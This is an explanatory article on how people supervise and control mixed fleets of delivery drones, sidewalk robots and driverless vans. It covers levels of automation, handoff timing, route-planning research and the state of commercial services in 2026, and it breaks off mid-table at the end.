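# Human supervision and autonomous control in mixed fleets of delivery drones and robots

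## Mixed delivery fleets and the people who control them

A mixed fleet is a delivery fleet in which one company plans the work of at least two kinds of unmanned vehicle together, such as small drones, sidewalk robots or driverless vans. A parcel may pass from a robot to a drone on its way to the customer, or a dispatcher (the person or program that assigns orders to vehicles) may pick whichever vehicle suits the order. A controller is a person who drives, assists or supervises the vehicles remotely. The operating company is the firm legally responsible for running the fleet.

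Controllers at first steered delivery drones and robots one at a time. Many now monitor several self-steering vehicles at once, and software has begun to share the monitoring. Few companies yet combine vehicle types, so most knowledge of controllers' work comes from fleets with only one type.

### The vehicles

A delivery drone is a small electric aircraft that flies low and usually lowers its parcel on a line instead of landing. The standard aircraft of Wing, Alphabet's drone company, cruises at about 65 mph (105 km/h) and carries roughly 2.5 pounds (1.1 kg). It can reach customers up to six miles from the pick-up point, according to Dallas Innovates' *Serve Robotics Partners with Wing to Load Dallas Drone Restaurant Deliveries*. The small load is the main weakness, but most restaurant meals may still be light enough. According to Browning's *DoorDash builds drone delivery around the restaurant*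 (2026), DoorDash, an American delivery platform, estimates from a limited sample that its own new drone could lift about 80% of typical US restaurant orders. Distance and weather rule out some of those orders. Drones also need open space to collect a parcel, which DroneDJ describes as hard to find in crowded city districts.

A sidewalk robot is a wheeled, battery-powered box with a locked compartment. The robots of Starship Technologies, which runs one of the largest such fleets, move at about 4 mph and carry around 20 pounds. Serve Robotics, whose early deliveries were mostly in Los Angeles, has robots that can carry 50 pounds of food up to 25 miles, according to the news site techyes (2024). Hot food goes cold long before the battery runs out, so the useful range is much shorter. The robots' main weakness is dealing with streets and sidewalks. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with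 delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, faults them for too often failing to understand the rules of the road or sidewalk. The Robot Report also points out that a driverless taxi's passenger comes to the curb, whereas a delivery robot has to find each shop's pick-up spot and then reach the customer's door.

DoorDash's robot, Dot, fits neither the sidewalk category nor the next one up. It drives on roads and in bike lanes at up to 20 mph and slows to walking pace on sidewalks. According to Fortune (2025), it weighs 350 pounds, stands nearly five feet tall and carries 30 pounds.

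Driverless vans keep to the road and carry many parcels at once. An early American example, Nuro's R2, carried about 420 pounds, and the federal exemption that allowed it on public roads in 2020 capped its speed at 25 mph. Vans of this kind commonly go 60 miles or more on a charge. Their weakness is the last few yards, since a van stops at the curb and someone or something else has to cover the distance to the door. Far heavier driverless vehicles exist too. Disrupts' *Einride and Lidl deploy first cab-less Level 4 truck on German roads* describes a truck with no driver's cab that hauls freight for a supermarket chain under a permit from the German motor transport authority. ("Level 4" means that the vehicle drives itself within set conditions and needs no person ready to take the wheel.)

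A carrier truck brings drones or robots close to the customers and releases them there. It has the speed, range and load of an ordinary truck, but each drone is still limited by its own. Timing is difficult because the truck and drones have to meet again, and whichever arrives first has to wait. Kantarci (2025), in *Machine Learning-Driven Truck–Drone Collaborative Delivery*, simulated 93 scenarios using a week of delivery data. Three drones working from five truck stops used the least energy, 36% less than the worst arrangement, a single drone working from four stops. This result concerns scheduling and was not tested with a real fleet. Most carrier trucks also have a driver. A truck that launches drones forms a mixed fleet only if it drives itself or also carries another kind of unmanned vehicle, because a mixed fleet needs at least two kinds.

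One reason to combine these machines is the difference in their travel times. At 4 mph, a sidewalk robot takes half an hour to cover two miles and an hour and a half to cover six. A drone at 65 mph flies six miles in under six minutes. But only the robot can collect a meal from a restaurant with no parking lot space to spare. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told DroneDJ that roughly half of all food deliveries fall within the robots' short radius, and Serve wanted to use drones for the rest.

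DoorDash makes a related argument from its own order data. More than 20% of its orders in 2025 travelled three to five miles, and DoorDash (2026) reports that these took nearly 25% longer on average than shorter ones, largely because couriers are harder to find for mid-range trips. The company therefore wants drones to take them. Upstarts Media's *Robots! Drones! How DoorDash Is Building In Autonomous Delivery* reports that robots like Dot would serve dense suburbs, and that DoorDash has no good answer yet for streets like those of New York City. Human couriers would keep the large orders and the deliveries to upper floors of apartment buildings. DoorDash has a commercial interest in this plan, but the travel-time arithmetic holds regardless.

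### One order from shop to door

The human jobs are easiest to understand by following a single order. The example below is based on a pilot project that Serve and Wing announced for Dallas in October 2024, in which a sidewalk robot collects food from a restaurant and transfers it to a drone (Reuters, *Serve Robotics ties up with Alphabet's unit for drone deliveries*, 2024). The order is a composite because some of the jobs come from other services.

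In a small fleet, a person can decide how each order will travel. DoorDash uses a program for this, which it calls an "AI dispatcher" (DoorDash, 2025). The program considers distance, weight, weather and traffic before it assigns a human courier, a robot or a drone, as Muller reported in *DoorDash expands menu of delivery options with custom-built drone* (2026). DoorDash supplies restaurants with a connected scale to weigh orders, and the reading can determine whether a drone or a robot is able to take an order at all, according to Restaurant Dive.

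A loader, usually a restaurant employee with other things to do, then puts the bag into the robot. DoorDash told Muller that getting orders out of busy kitchens and into the air may be harder than the flying, and it designed its loading equipment to add as little work as possible. At a drone company's own base, loaders may also change batteries and inspect the aircraft.

Suppose a delivery robot stops at a construction barrier. A remote assistant looks at the robot's camera feed and tells it which way to go around. If that isn't enough, a remote driver steers it past the barrier by video. One person may do both jobs, but they require different skills. The assistant has to judge a scene quickly, while the driver has to control a moving machine using delayed video. If neither can free the robot, a field crew retrieves it.

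The robot reaches Wing's loading station, a frame in a parking lot, and lifts the bag onto it. A hovering drone picks up the bag and leaves. In this design, the robot replaces a second loader.

The remote pilot is responsible for the flight but does not normally steer. The pilot checks that conditions allow a launch, follows the aircraft on a screen, and can order it to return or land. American rules treat a drone delivery company as a small airline, and the kind of certificate it holds depends partly on how many pilots it has. *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes certificates ranging from one for a single pilot to a standard one with no limit on size. Between them is a basic certificate, which allows at most five pilots and five aircraft.

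A company without permission to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where nobody watches the drone directly, needs a visual observer on the ground to keep the drone in view, scan the sky for other aircraft and warn the pilot. The observer has to stay in one place, so a service that depends on observers can hardly spread across a city. Some new services still need them. According to *DoorDash Air unveils a drone delivery system* (Popa, 2026), DoorDash obtained its airline certificate in July 2026 but still could not fly its own drone out of sight at the end of September. The FAA requires an exemption or waiver for BVLOS flight in addition to the certificate. As flights increase, the agency expects most drone deliveries to use drone traffic management (UTM), software through which companies share flight plans and keep aircraft apart.

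The drone lowers the bag into the customer's yard. Throughout the delivery, a fleet supervisor monitors the whole operation, including which vehicles are out, whether a storm is coming, and whether the assistants have a queue. The supervisor can ground the drones or move staff between tasks. The number of vehicles one supervisor can oversee depends largely on how often the vehicles need attention.

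Job titles vary between companies, and one person at one desk may do several of these jobs in an hour. The kind of control the person has over the vehicle at a given moment matters more than their title.

### Four forms of control

In direct remote control, one person steers one vehicle from a distance for the whole trip. Coco Robotics, a sidewalk-robot company, began this way around 2020, with people driving its robots over a video link. The company saves the courier's return trip to the restaurant, but it still pays for a driver's time on every delivery, and if the video link fails, no one is steering the vehicle.

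In remote assistance, a person answers the vehicle's request for help, perhaps by confirming that a gap is wide enough, and the vehicle then does the driving itself. DoorDash's *Meet Dot* describes an arrangement of this sort, in which remote operators can step in when Dot has a problem and a local team handles whatever they cannot solve. Fortune had reported in October 2025 that Dot had "no remote operating capabilities" and that field staff would have to go out to it. The two accounts agree if Fortune meant that nobody can drive Dot remotely, but DoorDash may also have added remote help later. Either way, the phrase "remote operation" is too vague to show what a person can do.

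Under supervision, the vehicles control themselves while a person watches and can intervene without waiting for a request. At Wing, for example, software plans and flies each route while a remote pilot monitors several aircraft at once and can call one back. A supervisor has to spot problems that the vehicle itself has missed, whereas a remote assistant can rely on the robot to stop and call. Supervision therefore requires continuous attention to machines that nearly always behave well.

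Autonomous operation has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the strong sense, no person can intervene. For example, a drone that loses its radio link performs a fallback manoeuvre (what a vehicle does by itself when it cannot continue, such as landing or flying home), and nobody can change its course until the link returns. In the weak sense, a person could intervene but nobody expects one to. Dot's remote helpers, for example, do nothing during a trip unless something goes wrong.

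A single delivery can involve all four forms. The robot in the Dallas example drives itself for ten minutes, calls an assistant, has a driver take over for thirty seconds, and then resumes driving itself. The drone that follows it flies under supervision until its link drops. One label for a vehicle may therefore not describe its whole trip.

### Levels of automation

Engineers met this problem long before delivery robots. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on machines that worked underwater at the end of a slow communication link. They proposed ten levels of automation that divide a decision between a person and a computer. Later authors reworded the list. The version now in common use, which Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements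 on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, also follow, runs like this:

1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one action.
5. It carries out that action if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
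8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it judges that it should.
10. It decides and acts on its own and ignores the person.

At level 2, the dispatcher chooses a vehicle from a screen that shows every courier, robot and drone within reach. At level 4, the screen highlights the drone as the suggested choice. At level 7, the system sends the drone and then notifies the dispatcher. DoorDash's public descriptions of its dispatch program don't mention a person confirming each assignment, which suggests that the decision is made at level 7 or above.

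The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal because it changes what happens when the person doesn't respond. At both levels, the computer proposes an action and the person can reject it. Level 5 requires the person's approval, so the computer does nothing without a response, whereas level 6 gives the person only a veto, so the computer goes ahead.

Suppose one controller supervises 20 vehicles that each propose six actions an hour, and a sensible judgement takes 15 seconds. That makes 120 judgements, or 30 minutes of work, every hour. If every action needs approval, the controller can just about keep up, although vehicles will sometimes queue. If actions instead go ahead unless the controller vetoes them within ten seconds, no vehicle waits long. But because a judgement takes 15 seconds, most actions will go ahead before the controller has decided, so in practice the controller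 loses most of the veto power set out in the company's documents.

Which rule is safer depends on the vehicle. A sidewalk robot that waits for approval blocks some pavement. A drone that waits in the air uses up its battery, so an approval rule for drones needs a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer comes. A mixed fleet may well need both rules on one controller's screen, and the controller then has to remember what each machine will do without a response.

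Sheridan and Verplank's list distinguishes levels of autonomy by who decides, which other measures can miss. Atyabi and colleagues tried three such measures on three imaginary underwater vehicles: one fully autonomous, one partly autonomous, and one operated by a person throughout. A measure from the Draper Laboratory in the United States gave all three vehicles the same score because it rates what the whole system can do, and a vehicle with a skilled operator on a good link can do as much as one that manages alone. The same omission would matter for delivery, where a customer who sees a robot cross the road smoothly cannot tell whether a person is driving it.

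Still, a single number leaves out too much. The lower levels describe how the computer helps a person choose, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person afterwards. The list doesn't cover who looked at the street or who interpreted the picture.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four functions, based roughly on the stages in which people process information, and rated the automation of each one separately. The functions are gathering information by sensing and recording, analysing it to draw inferences and make predictions, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The ten levels best describe the third function, choosing an action. A system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another. They wanted designers to set the level for each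 function by considering first how it would affect the people involved, including their workload and awareness of the situation, and then how reliable the automation was and how serious its mistakes would be.

The table applies the four functions to a drone in cruising flight and a sidewalk robot stopped at a construction barrier, both in the same hypothetical mixed fleet. The ratings are illustrative and do not describe any particular company's system.

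| Function | Drone in cruising flight | Sidewalk robot at a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High. Sensors report position, wind and battery; the pilot sees a summary. | Shared. Cameras and other sensors map the scene, and the remote assistant looks at the video too. |
| Analysing it | High. Software predicts the battery charge on arrival and any conflict with other flights. | Low. The robot detects a barrier, and the assistant works out whether pedestrians may go round it. |
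| Deciding | Level 6 or 7. Software changes the route, and the pilot can veto the change or hears of it afterwards. | Level 5. The robot proposes a path and waits for approval. |
| Acting | High. The aircraft flies itself. | High. The robot drives the approved path itself. |

The drone and the robot match on acting, the part that a bystander sees, but differ on every step that leads up to it. The robot's profile also changes within a minute. On the clear pavement before the barrier, it would have scored much like the drone. A mixed fleet therefore has no single level of autonomy, and an average across its vehicles would be of little use for planning staffing. Two fleets could have the same average while one needs people who can interpret street scenes and the other needs people who can judge weather.

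### How large the services are in 2026

Drone delivery in the United States has moved beyond trials, mostly in drone-only fleets. Wing had completed well over one million commercial deliveries by June 2026, according to its statement in sUAS News' *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026). Its service with Walmart was open to more than 3 million customers by October, as Compton reported in *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (2026), and the two companies are working toward more than 270 stores. In November Walmart announced 300 more sites with another drone company, Zipline, which Silberstein (2026), in *Walmart more than doubles planned drone delivery sites*, expects to open over several years. Only 21 Walmart–Zipline sites were already running, according to Daily Voice's *Walmart Increasing Drone Deliveries To Hundreds Of New Locations*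 (2026). Uber and Zipline are aiming for one million drone deliveries a day, with the first flights due in late 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership*.

Growth has not been smooth everywhere. Popa reported that Manna, an Irish drone company, flew 300,000 orders over Dublin and Cork and then paused because there was no national policy. Few American companies are licensed so far. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) counts seven certified drone carriers at the end of 2025, and DoorDash has since become the eighth.

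Starship had 1,200 ground robots in June 2026. It had offered deliveries on more than 60 college campuses and was about to move the fleet to cities, according to King (2026) in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. This fleet also has only one vehicle type, and its robots are likely to need more help on busier city streets than on fairly orderly campus paths.

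Combined service is much rarer. DoorDash comes closest among the large companies, since one program already assigns orders to human couriers, to Dot, and to partner companies' robots and drones. By July 2026, drones had delivered tens of thousands of the more than 10 billion orders in DoorDash's history, or fewer than one in 100,000. The current share must be higher, because most of those orders predate its drones, but the company says human couriers still handle the vast majority of its millions of daily deliveries. Its own two vehicles do not yet operate in the same city. Dot works in and around Phoenix, and in October DoorDash was still preparing the first pilot deliveries with its own drone, in Northern California.

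## How unlike vehicles share one delivery

DoorDash's dispatch program can send one order by robot and the next by drone, and the two machines never have to meet. In the Dallas plan, the robot and the drone handle the same bag. Both arrangements could be called cooperation, but a late robot causes much more trouble in the Dallas plan.

### What counts as cooperation

Two vehicles cooperate on a delivery if at least one has a step it cannot carry out until the other has done its part. A simple test is whether one vehicle could still finish its own job if the other stopped halfway.

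A carrier and its smaller vehicles count as cooperating under this test. The drone can't start until the truck has parked within range of the customer, and the truck has to be in the right place when the drone comes back. Vehicles in a relay also cooperate, since each one carries the parcel over part of the route and hands it to the next. When a robot hands a parcel to a drone, the drone can fly without the robot's help, but it has nothing to deliver until the robot arrives.

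Joint carrying, in which several vehicles hold one load together, requires the closest coordination. The vehicles must move in sync for the whole trip, and if one fails, the others must immediately take on its share of the weight. Fagundes-Júnior, Barcelos and colleagues (2025) note in *UAV–UGV Formation for Delivery Missions* that a group of drones can carry a heavy load together, but that battery use becomes a serious problem over long distances. (UAV and UGV stand for unmanned aerial vehicle and unmanned ground vehicle.) A group of only drones would also not be a mixed fleet.

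Vehicles that share only a dispatcher do not cooperate in this sense. If a DoorDash robot stalls in Phoenix, a drone carrying someone else's order continues as planned. The vehicles still form a mixed fleet, and the stall may well change which vehicle gets the next order. But only the robot's controller has to deal with the stall, whereas in a relay it would also affect whoever is watching the drone.

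### Planning routes for a truck and a drone

With a carrier, someone has to decide where the truck will stop, which customers the drone will serve from each stop, and in what order. *Planning Paths for Package Delivery in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* (Mathew, Smith and Waslander, 2015) combines these choices into a single mathematical problem, the Heterogeneous Delivery Problem, where "heterogeneous" means that the vehicles differ. The truck can move only along streets, and it carries all the parcels and one small drone. The drone holds one parcel at a time, so it has to return to the truck after every delivery. Both vehicles start and finish at a warehouse, and the drone has to visit every customer exactly once.

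The map is a network of points. Some points are places where the truck can safely stop, and others are customers. Streets connect the stops, and a flight path connects a stop to a customer if the drone can reach the customer from there. Every connection has a cost, and the planner looks for the pair of routes with the lowest total:

total cost = drone flying + truck driving alone + truck driving with the drone on board

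If cost means fuel, the truck uses about the same amount with or without the drone, and the drone adds little. The planner can also deliberately raise one of the three costs. For example, if the cost of the truck driving alone is set very high, the lowest-cost plan keeps the drone on the truck between stops.

This problem is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem, the classic puzzle of finding the shortest tour through a set of towns. If each customer can be reached from only one stop and flights don't count towards the total, the task is simply to find the shortest tour of the stops. No known method can quickly find the shortest tour for every large set of towns. Mathew and colleagues therefore converted their problem into the generalised travelling salesman problem, a closely related one that existing software handles well. In this version, the towns are divided into groups,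 and the salesman has to visit exactly one town in each group.

In the delivery version, each customer becomes a group, and the "towns" in that group are the stops from which the drone can reach the customer. A stop within range of three customers appears in three groups. Picking one stop from each group and ordering the groups determines where the drone takes off for each customer and the order of the deliveries.

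The planner then needs a cost for moving from one group to the next. Suppose the drone has just served customer A from stop 1 and must next serve customer B from stop 2. It can fly back to stop 1 and ride to stop 2 on the truck, or it can fly straight from A to stop 2 while the truck drives there alone. These are the only two options, so the planner calculates both costs and keeps the lower one. Once every such move has a cost, the planner can treat the truck and drone as one imaginary salesman moving between groups. The best tour for the salesman converts back into the best routes for the truck and the drone.

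When both vehicles are moving at once and the aim is to finish early, the planner has to use the later of their arrival times rather than adding up their travel times. Suppose the drone takes 20 seconds to fly from stop 1 to customer A and 45 seconds to fly from A to stop 2, while the truck takes 60 seconds to drive between the stops. If the drone returns to the truck and rides, the team reaches stop 2 after 20 + 20 + 60 = 100 seconds. If they travel separately, the drone arrives after 65 seconds and the truck after 60, so the team is ready after 65 seconds. The same rule applies to handoffs.

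On an ordinary laptop, the software planned a route for 30 customers and 100 possible stops in 5.7 seconds. It finds good routes but does not guarantee the best one. Mathew and colleagues also planned 17 deliveries on a real street map of Waterloo, Ontario, where using the drone would roughly halve the truck's driving distance. A second plan, designed to save time, would take 1 hour 23 minutes, about 35% less than a truck alone. This comparison assumes that a person needs only 30 seconds to carry each parcel from the truck to the door, which seems optimistic, so the real saving could be larger. No vehicles drove or flew these computed routes.

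The method also assumes that every parcel is on the truck before it leaves. This suits parcel rounds planned the night before, but not restaurant orders that come in one at a time.

People keep several jobs in this design. Someone drives the truck unless it is driverless, and a human-driven truck with one drone is not a mixed fleet. A person or a machine can change the drone's batteries. The Waterloo plan also limits flights to 150 metres so that somebody can keep the drone in view. That is difficult in the quicker pattern, in which the truck drives off while the drone is in the air, because the driver can hardly watch both the road and the drone. The truck might need a second crew member, whose wages are not included in the calculated savings.

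### Timing a handoff

In a direct handoff, both vehicles have to be present, so the second leg starts at:

the later of the two arrivals + the transfer time

Take a meal that has to travel 6.4 km. A robot carries it the first 400 metres at 1.5 metres per second, which takes 4 minutes 27 seconds. The transfer takes 60 seconds. A drone then flies the remaining 6 km at 25 metres per second, which takes 4 minutes. If the drone is ready when the robot arrives, the whole trip takes about 9.5 minutes. The robot alone would need 71 minutes. (These speeds are illustrative, and the sum leaves out the kitchen, the take-off and the lowering of the bag.)

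The robot covers 6% of the distance but takes 47% of the time. It takes about as long to travel one metre of sidewalk as the drone takes to fly 17 metres. Moving the handoff point 100 metres closer to the restaurant would save about 63 seconds, even with four more seconds of flying. A drone that flew 25% faster would save only 48 seconds. The location of the handoff point may therefore matter more than the choice of aircraft.

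The relay's advantage also depends on when the drone is available. If a drone is already waiting, the relay beats the robot alone once the flight is longer than about 100 metres. If the drone arrives ten minutes after the robot, the flight has to be longer than about 1 km.

Uncertain arrival times make this worse, even if neither vehicle is late on average. Suppose the robot and the drone each arrive at minute 5 or minute 7, with equal chances and independently of each other. Each arrives at minute 6 on average. The handoff needs both vehicles, so it can start at minute 5 only a quarter of the time and otherwise starts at minute 7. It therefore starts at minute 6.5 on average, half a minute later than a timetable built on the two averages would have it. More vehicles or more variable traffic would widen the gap.

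One late robot can also delay deliveries to customers whose own robots were on time. Suppose one drone takes bags from four robots, with a handoff planned every 12 minutes. The transfer takes 1 minute and the drone's round trip takes 9, so each cycle has 2 minutes to spare. Robot A gets stuck at a crossing and arrives 6 minutes late.

| Robot | Planned handoff | Robot arrives | Drone arrives | Handoff starts | Minutes late |
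|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00 | 12:06 | 12:00 | 12:06 | 6 |
| B | 12:12 | 12:12 | 12:16 | 12:16 | 4 |
| C | 12:24 | 12:24 | 12:26 | 12:26 | 2 |
| D | 12:36 | 12:36 | 12:36 | 12:36 | 0 |

A six-minute delay to one robot has made three customers wait a total of 12 extra minutes. The spare time in each cycle gradually absorbs the delay. Without that spare time, every later order that day would also be six minutes late. However, it also means each drone makes fewer deliveries.

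A hovering drone drains its battery while it waits, so a sensible schedule would have the robot arrive slightly early, although the food would cool a little.

If a loading station can hold the bag, the robot and drone don't have to meet. The robot leaves the bag and goes back to work, and the drone collects it later. The bag still can't fly until both vehicles have been to the station, so in the example above all three customers would wait just as long. But robots B and C could leave on time for their next restaurants, and the drone could stay at its base until bag A was ready instead of hovering. If several drones served the station, whichever was free could take the next bag, which would also shorten the customers' delays.

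This works only while the station has space. If the station has room for only one bag and the drone is late, the next robot has nowhere to put its bag and has to wait.

Fixed pick-up points simplify route planning too. Mathew and colleagues examined a special case in which a drone collects parcels from several fixed warehouses, without a truck. For the same 30 customers, planning took 0.45 seconds instead of 5.7, partly because the planner no longer had to arrange for two moving vehicles to meet.

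### Serve and Wing in Dallas

The pilot that Serve and Wing announced in October 2024 relied on a loading station of this kind, which Wing calls the Autoloader. The robot would travel only a few blocks to reach it, according to FreightWaves' *Self-flying drones, self-driving robots combine to deliver in Dallas*, and the companies expected to offer 30-minute deliveries across the whole city. By the arithmetic above, travel would take about ten of those minutes, leaving roughly 20 for preparing the food and any waiting.

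Store employees normally bring orders to the Autoloader, and many restaurants have no room for one outside. If a robot carried orders to the Autoloader, a restaurant would not need to change its premises. A restaurant employee would still have had to put the bag in the robot, although Dallas Innovates presented the plan as the end of human loading.

The relay probably never reached regular service. According to the companies' timetable in RoboticsTomorrow's *Serve Robotics and Wing Partner to Expand Autonomous Delivery*, selected orders would travel this way "in the coming months". Reuters had described the pilot as Serve's entry into the Dallas market. Serve did enter that market in April 2025, but Robotics & Automation News (2025) describes an ordinary sidewalk service, in which robots take meals to Uber Eats customers in and around the Uptown district.

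In its results for 2024, Serve Robotics listed the Wing agreement among its new partnerships but gave no number of deliveries. In the main points of its 2025 results, published in March, Serve Robotics (2026) included 2,000 robots in 20 cities and a new partnership with DoorDash but did not mention Wing. *Manna Integrates Ground Robots*, a short summary by the market research firm Sacra, does report that Serve and Wing are "now testing" handoffs, but it gives no date, place or number of flights. The companies may have run private tests, but there is no good evidence that customers in Dallas could order a meal that travelled by both robot and drone.

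### Manna's plan for ground robots

Manna, an Irish drone company, has proposed a shorter relay, in which a robot waits outside a restaurant and carries the food 100 or 200 metres to the drone base, a job that human runners have done. In *Bobby Healy, founder & CEO of Manna, on drone delivery*, Healy tells Asplund that drones need a busy base to make money, but suburban restaurants are scattered. One of Manna's Dublin bases was at a shopping mall with 70 or 80 restaurants, most of which did not have the staff to carry bags to the drones.

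Manna's average flight in Dublin lasted 2 minutes 50 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 2 minutes 13 seconds to cover 200 metres, nearly as long as the flight. It could make at most 13 round trips an hour, even if every bag was ready when the robot arrived. A standard Manna base has four drones and can handle just over 30 deliveries an hour, so it would need at least three robots to keep it supplied over that distance.

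A late robot would disrupt the drones' quick turnaround. Healy said a drone can land, take a new parcel and leave in under 60 seconds at busy times. If it had to meet a robot directly, a one-minute delay would double its time on the ground. Manna would probably need shelves or another buffer at the base, which would serve the same purpose as Wing's loading station. Staff at the base would also keep their current work, which at Manna's site in Finland includes scanning and weighing each bag before it flies.

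The robots still appear to be only a plan. Manna stopped its Irish deliveries in June 2026 to focus on the United States, Britain and other markets, according to sUAS News' *Manna Air Delivery Announces Strategic Pause of Delivery Operations* (2026). Three weeks later it announced a large new base in Oklahoma. Its statement, in sUAS News' *Manna Air Delivery Launches U.S. Operations in Tulsa* (2026), describes remotely monitored drones that lower parcels to customers but does not mention ground robots.

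Some Chinese drone companies deliver without a ground vehicle, so their services are not mixed fleets. Healy described services in which the drone lands on a street kiosk and the customer walks over to collect the food. The kiosk holds the parcel much as a loading station does, but at the end of the flight rather than the start, and the customer carries it the rest of the way in place of a second vehicle.

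For now, drones and robots can share a dispatcher more easily than they can share the delivery of a single parcel. DoorDash already offers both kinds of vehicle through partners that include the drone companies Flytrex and Wing and the robot companies Coco and Serve, according to Sacra.

### A drone that moves a load between robots

Fagundes-Júnior and colleagues tested a physical handoff in 2025 with one drone and two small wheeled robots. In their design, a ground robot that is stopped by a ditch or a broken bridge sends a control station a request for help. A second robot sets out on the far side of the obstacle, towing a trailer with a drone on it. The drone takes off, picks up the load from the first robot, carries it across to the second and lands back on the trailer. The design combines a carrier with a relay that has two handoffs. Only one vehicle holds the load at any moment, so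 it is not joint carrying.

All three vehicles kept moving, because stopping would waste time. The drone had to estimate each robot's position and speed and match them. It held the load with an electromagnet, which switched on only when the drone was close enough to the metal plate on top of the load. That saved battery power and kept the magnet off if the drone missed its target.

The transfers worked, but in very easy conditions. Fixed indoor cameras tracked the robots, the drone and the load, so the vehicles did not have to find one another with their own sensors, as they would have to outdoors. A separate computer calculated their movements 30 times a second, and the robots followed preset paths at about 0.4 metres per second, roughly a third of walking pace. The load and its electronics weighed 165 grams. There were no pedestrians and no wind. The test shows that a drone can move a light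 load from one moving robot to another when both robots' positions are tracked precisely, but not how often the handoff would fail on a street.

In the proposed service, a person decides whether to send help. When the robot reports that it is stuck, the operator at the control station sends whichever robots are available. This resembles remote assistance, but the operator sends another vehicle instead of telling the first one what to do. Operators would also manage the orders and keep the system running. The researchers chose the obstacle and the paths before the experiment, so nobody had to decide under pressure whether to send help.

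### A van with drones, robots and a working driver

The most complete mixed fleet in these studies exists only in simulation. In *Parcel Delivery for Smart Cities*, Gerrits and Schuur (2021) modeled a delivery van that carries drones, sidewalk robots and a driver. They had the driver deliver parcels too, because some customers do not want a machine at the door and some deliveries involve unpacking.

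The van parks at the end of a side street and does not enter it. Drones deliver light parcels along the whole street. The driver takes heavy parcels to the nearer houses on foot, and robots take heavy parcels to the farther ones. A second worker stays in the van to load the drones and robots and send them out. The driver and each drone and robot carry one parcel at a time. The van can't move on until they have all come back.

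The goal is for the driver, robots and drones to finish at the same time. If the driver and two robots all travel at 5 km/h, the driver should deliver the heavy parcels for the nearest 58% of the street. That covers more houses than the robots' share, but the trips are shorter, so the driver and each robot spend the same time travelling. The drones then adjust their speed to finish at the same time. If light parcels are five times as common as heavy ones, each drone must fly at 75 km/h divided by the number of drones, or about 19 km/h for four drones.

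The table shows the average time to finish deliveries in a neighbourhood of 20 side streets of moderately varied length, where one house in five gets a parcel.

| Share of heavy parcels | Driver alone, van enters streets | Driver and 6 drones | 2 robots and 4 drones | Driver, 2 robots and 4 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.86 hours | 1.21 hours | 0.61 hours | 0.57 hours |
| 10% | 1.86 hours | 2.15 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.90 hours |
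| 20% | 1.86 hours | 4.08 hours | 1.67 hours | 1.41 hours |

Both machines help a lot when there are few heavy parcels. When there are many, adding only drones more than doubles the time, because the driver has to carry every heavy parcel on foot from the end of the street. Part of this result comes from the simulation's rules. The van may enter side streets only when the driver works alone, and the driver never carries several parcels at once on a trolley, as Gerrits and Schuur acknowledge. A real driver would probably do better than the table suggests.

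The best mix of vehicles also had unexpectedly few drones. When the van had room for six machines, four robots and two drones finished soonest, even though 90% of the parcels were light enough to fly. Gerrits and Schuur attribute this to their timing rule, which slows the drones down as their number grows. But each extra drone also takes the place of a robot, and the heavy parcels take the longest to deliver. A company that chose its fleet by counting light and heavy parcels could buy too many drones.

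In the simulation, the full team saves much less labour than time. When 10% of parcels are heavy, it finishes in 0.90 hours, compared with 1.86 for a driver working alone. But the team needs two people, the driver and the worker in the van, so it uses 1.80 hours of paid work. Robots and drones without a delivering driver need 0.97 hours of paid work if the worker who loads them can also drive the van.

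In the simulation, speeds are fixed, there is no traffic or wind, and no robot gets stuck. On a real street, the van would have to wait until all six machines and the driver had returned. If each of the seven had a 95% chance of being on time, independently of the others, all would be on time at only about 70% of stops. At the other stops, the worker in the van would have to decide whether to wait, go and look for the missing machine, or leave it for someone else to collect.

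## Automated dispatch, routing and traffic separation

The van in the simulation followed a plan fixed before it set out. A restaurant platform's software has to keep updating which orders each vehicle takes, in what sequence and by what route, as orders arrive and vehicles drop out. Drones also need a path clear of other companies' drones.

At large companies, software makes most of these choices for individual orders. People set its goals, such as how many extra cents a saved minute is worth, and handle the orders that no vehicle can take.

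### Three orders for a drone and a robot

Suppose a restaurant has three orders ready, and a drone and a road robot are waiting outside. Order A weighs 12 pounds and is going 1 mile, order B weighs 2 pounds and is going 3 miles, and order C weighs 3 pounds and is going 2 miles.

The payload limits come from DoorDash's *Building the Future of Autonomous Delivery*, a set of slides for Kentucky legislators. A drone carries orders under 5 pounds, and the robot, Dot, carries up to 30. The remaining numbers are illustrative. The drone flies a mile in 1 minute and has enough charge for 8 miles. The robot takes 5 minutes per mile and has enough charge for 10. Each carries one order at a time and must return to the restaurant, and recharging takes too long to help. Loading time is ignored.

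There are eight ways to divide three orders between two vehicles. Four of them put A on the drone, which can't lift it. Of the other four, one has the drone fly both B and C, which takes 10 miles, and one has the robot do everything, which takes 12. Neither vehicle has the charge for that, so two plans remain:

- The drone takes B, and the robot takes A and then C. The customers wait 5 minutes for A, 3 for B and 20 for C, a total of 28.
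- The drone takes C, and the robot takes A and then B. The customers wait 5 minutes for A, 25 for B and 2 for C, a total of 32.

The first plan is better, even though the drone could reach C's customer sooner than B's. The drone needs only one more minute for the longer trip, but the robot would need five.

If the wind picks up and cuts the drone's remaining range to 5 miles, the drone can no longer make the 6-mile round trip to B, so the second plan becomes the best one. If stronger gusts then ground the drone, the robot can still deliver A and C, but that leaves it with 4 miles of charge, too little for B.

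| Conditions | Drone takes | Robot takes | Wait for A, B and C (minutes) |
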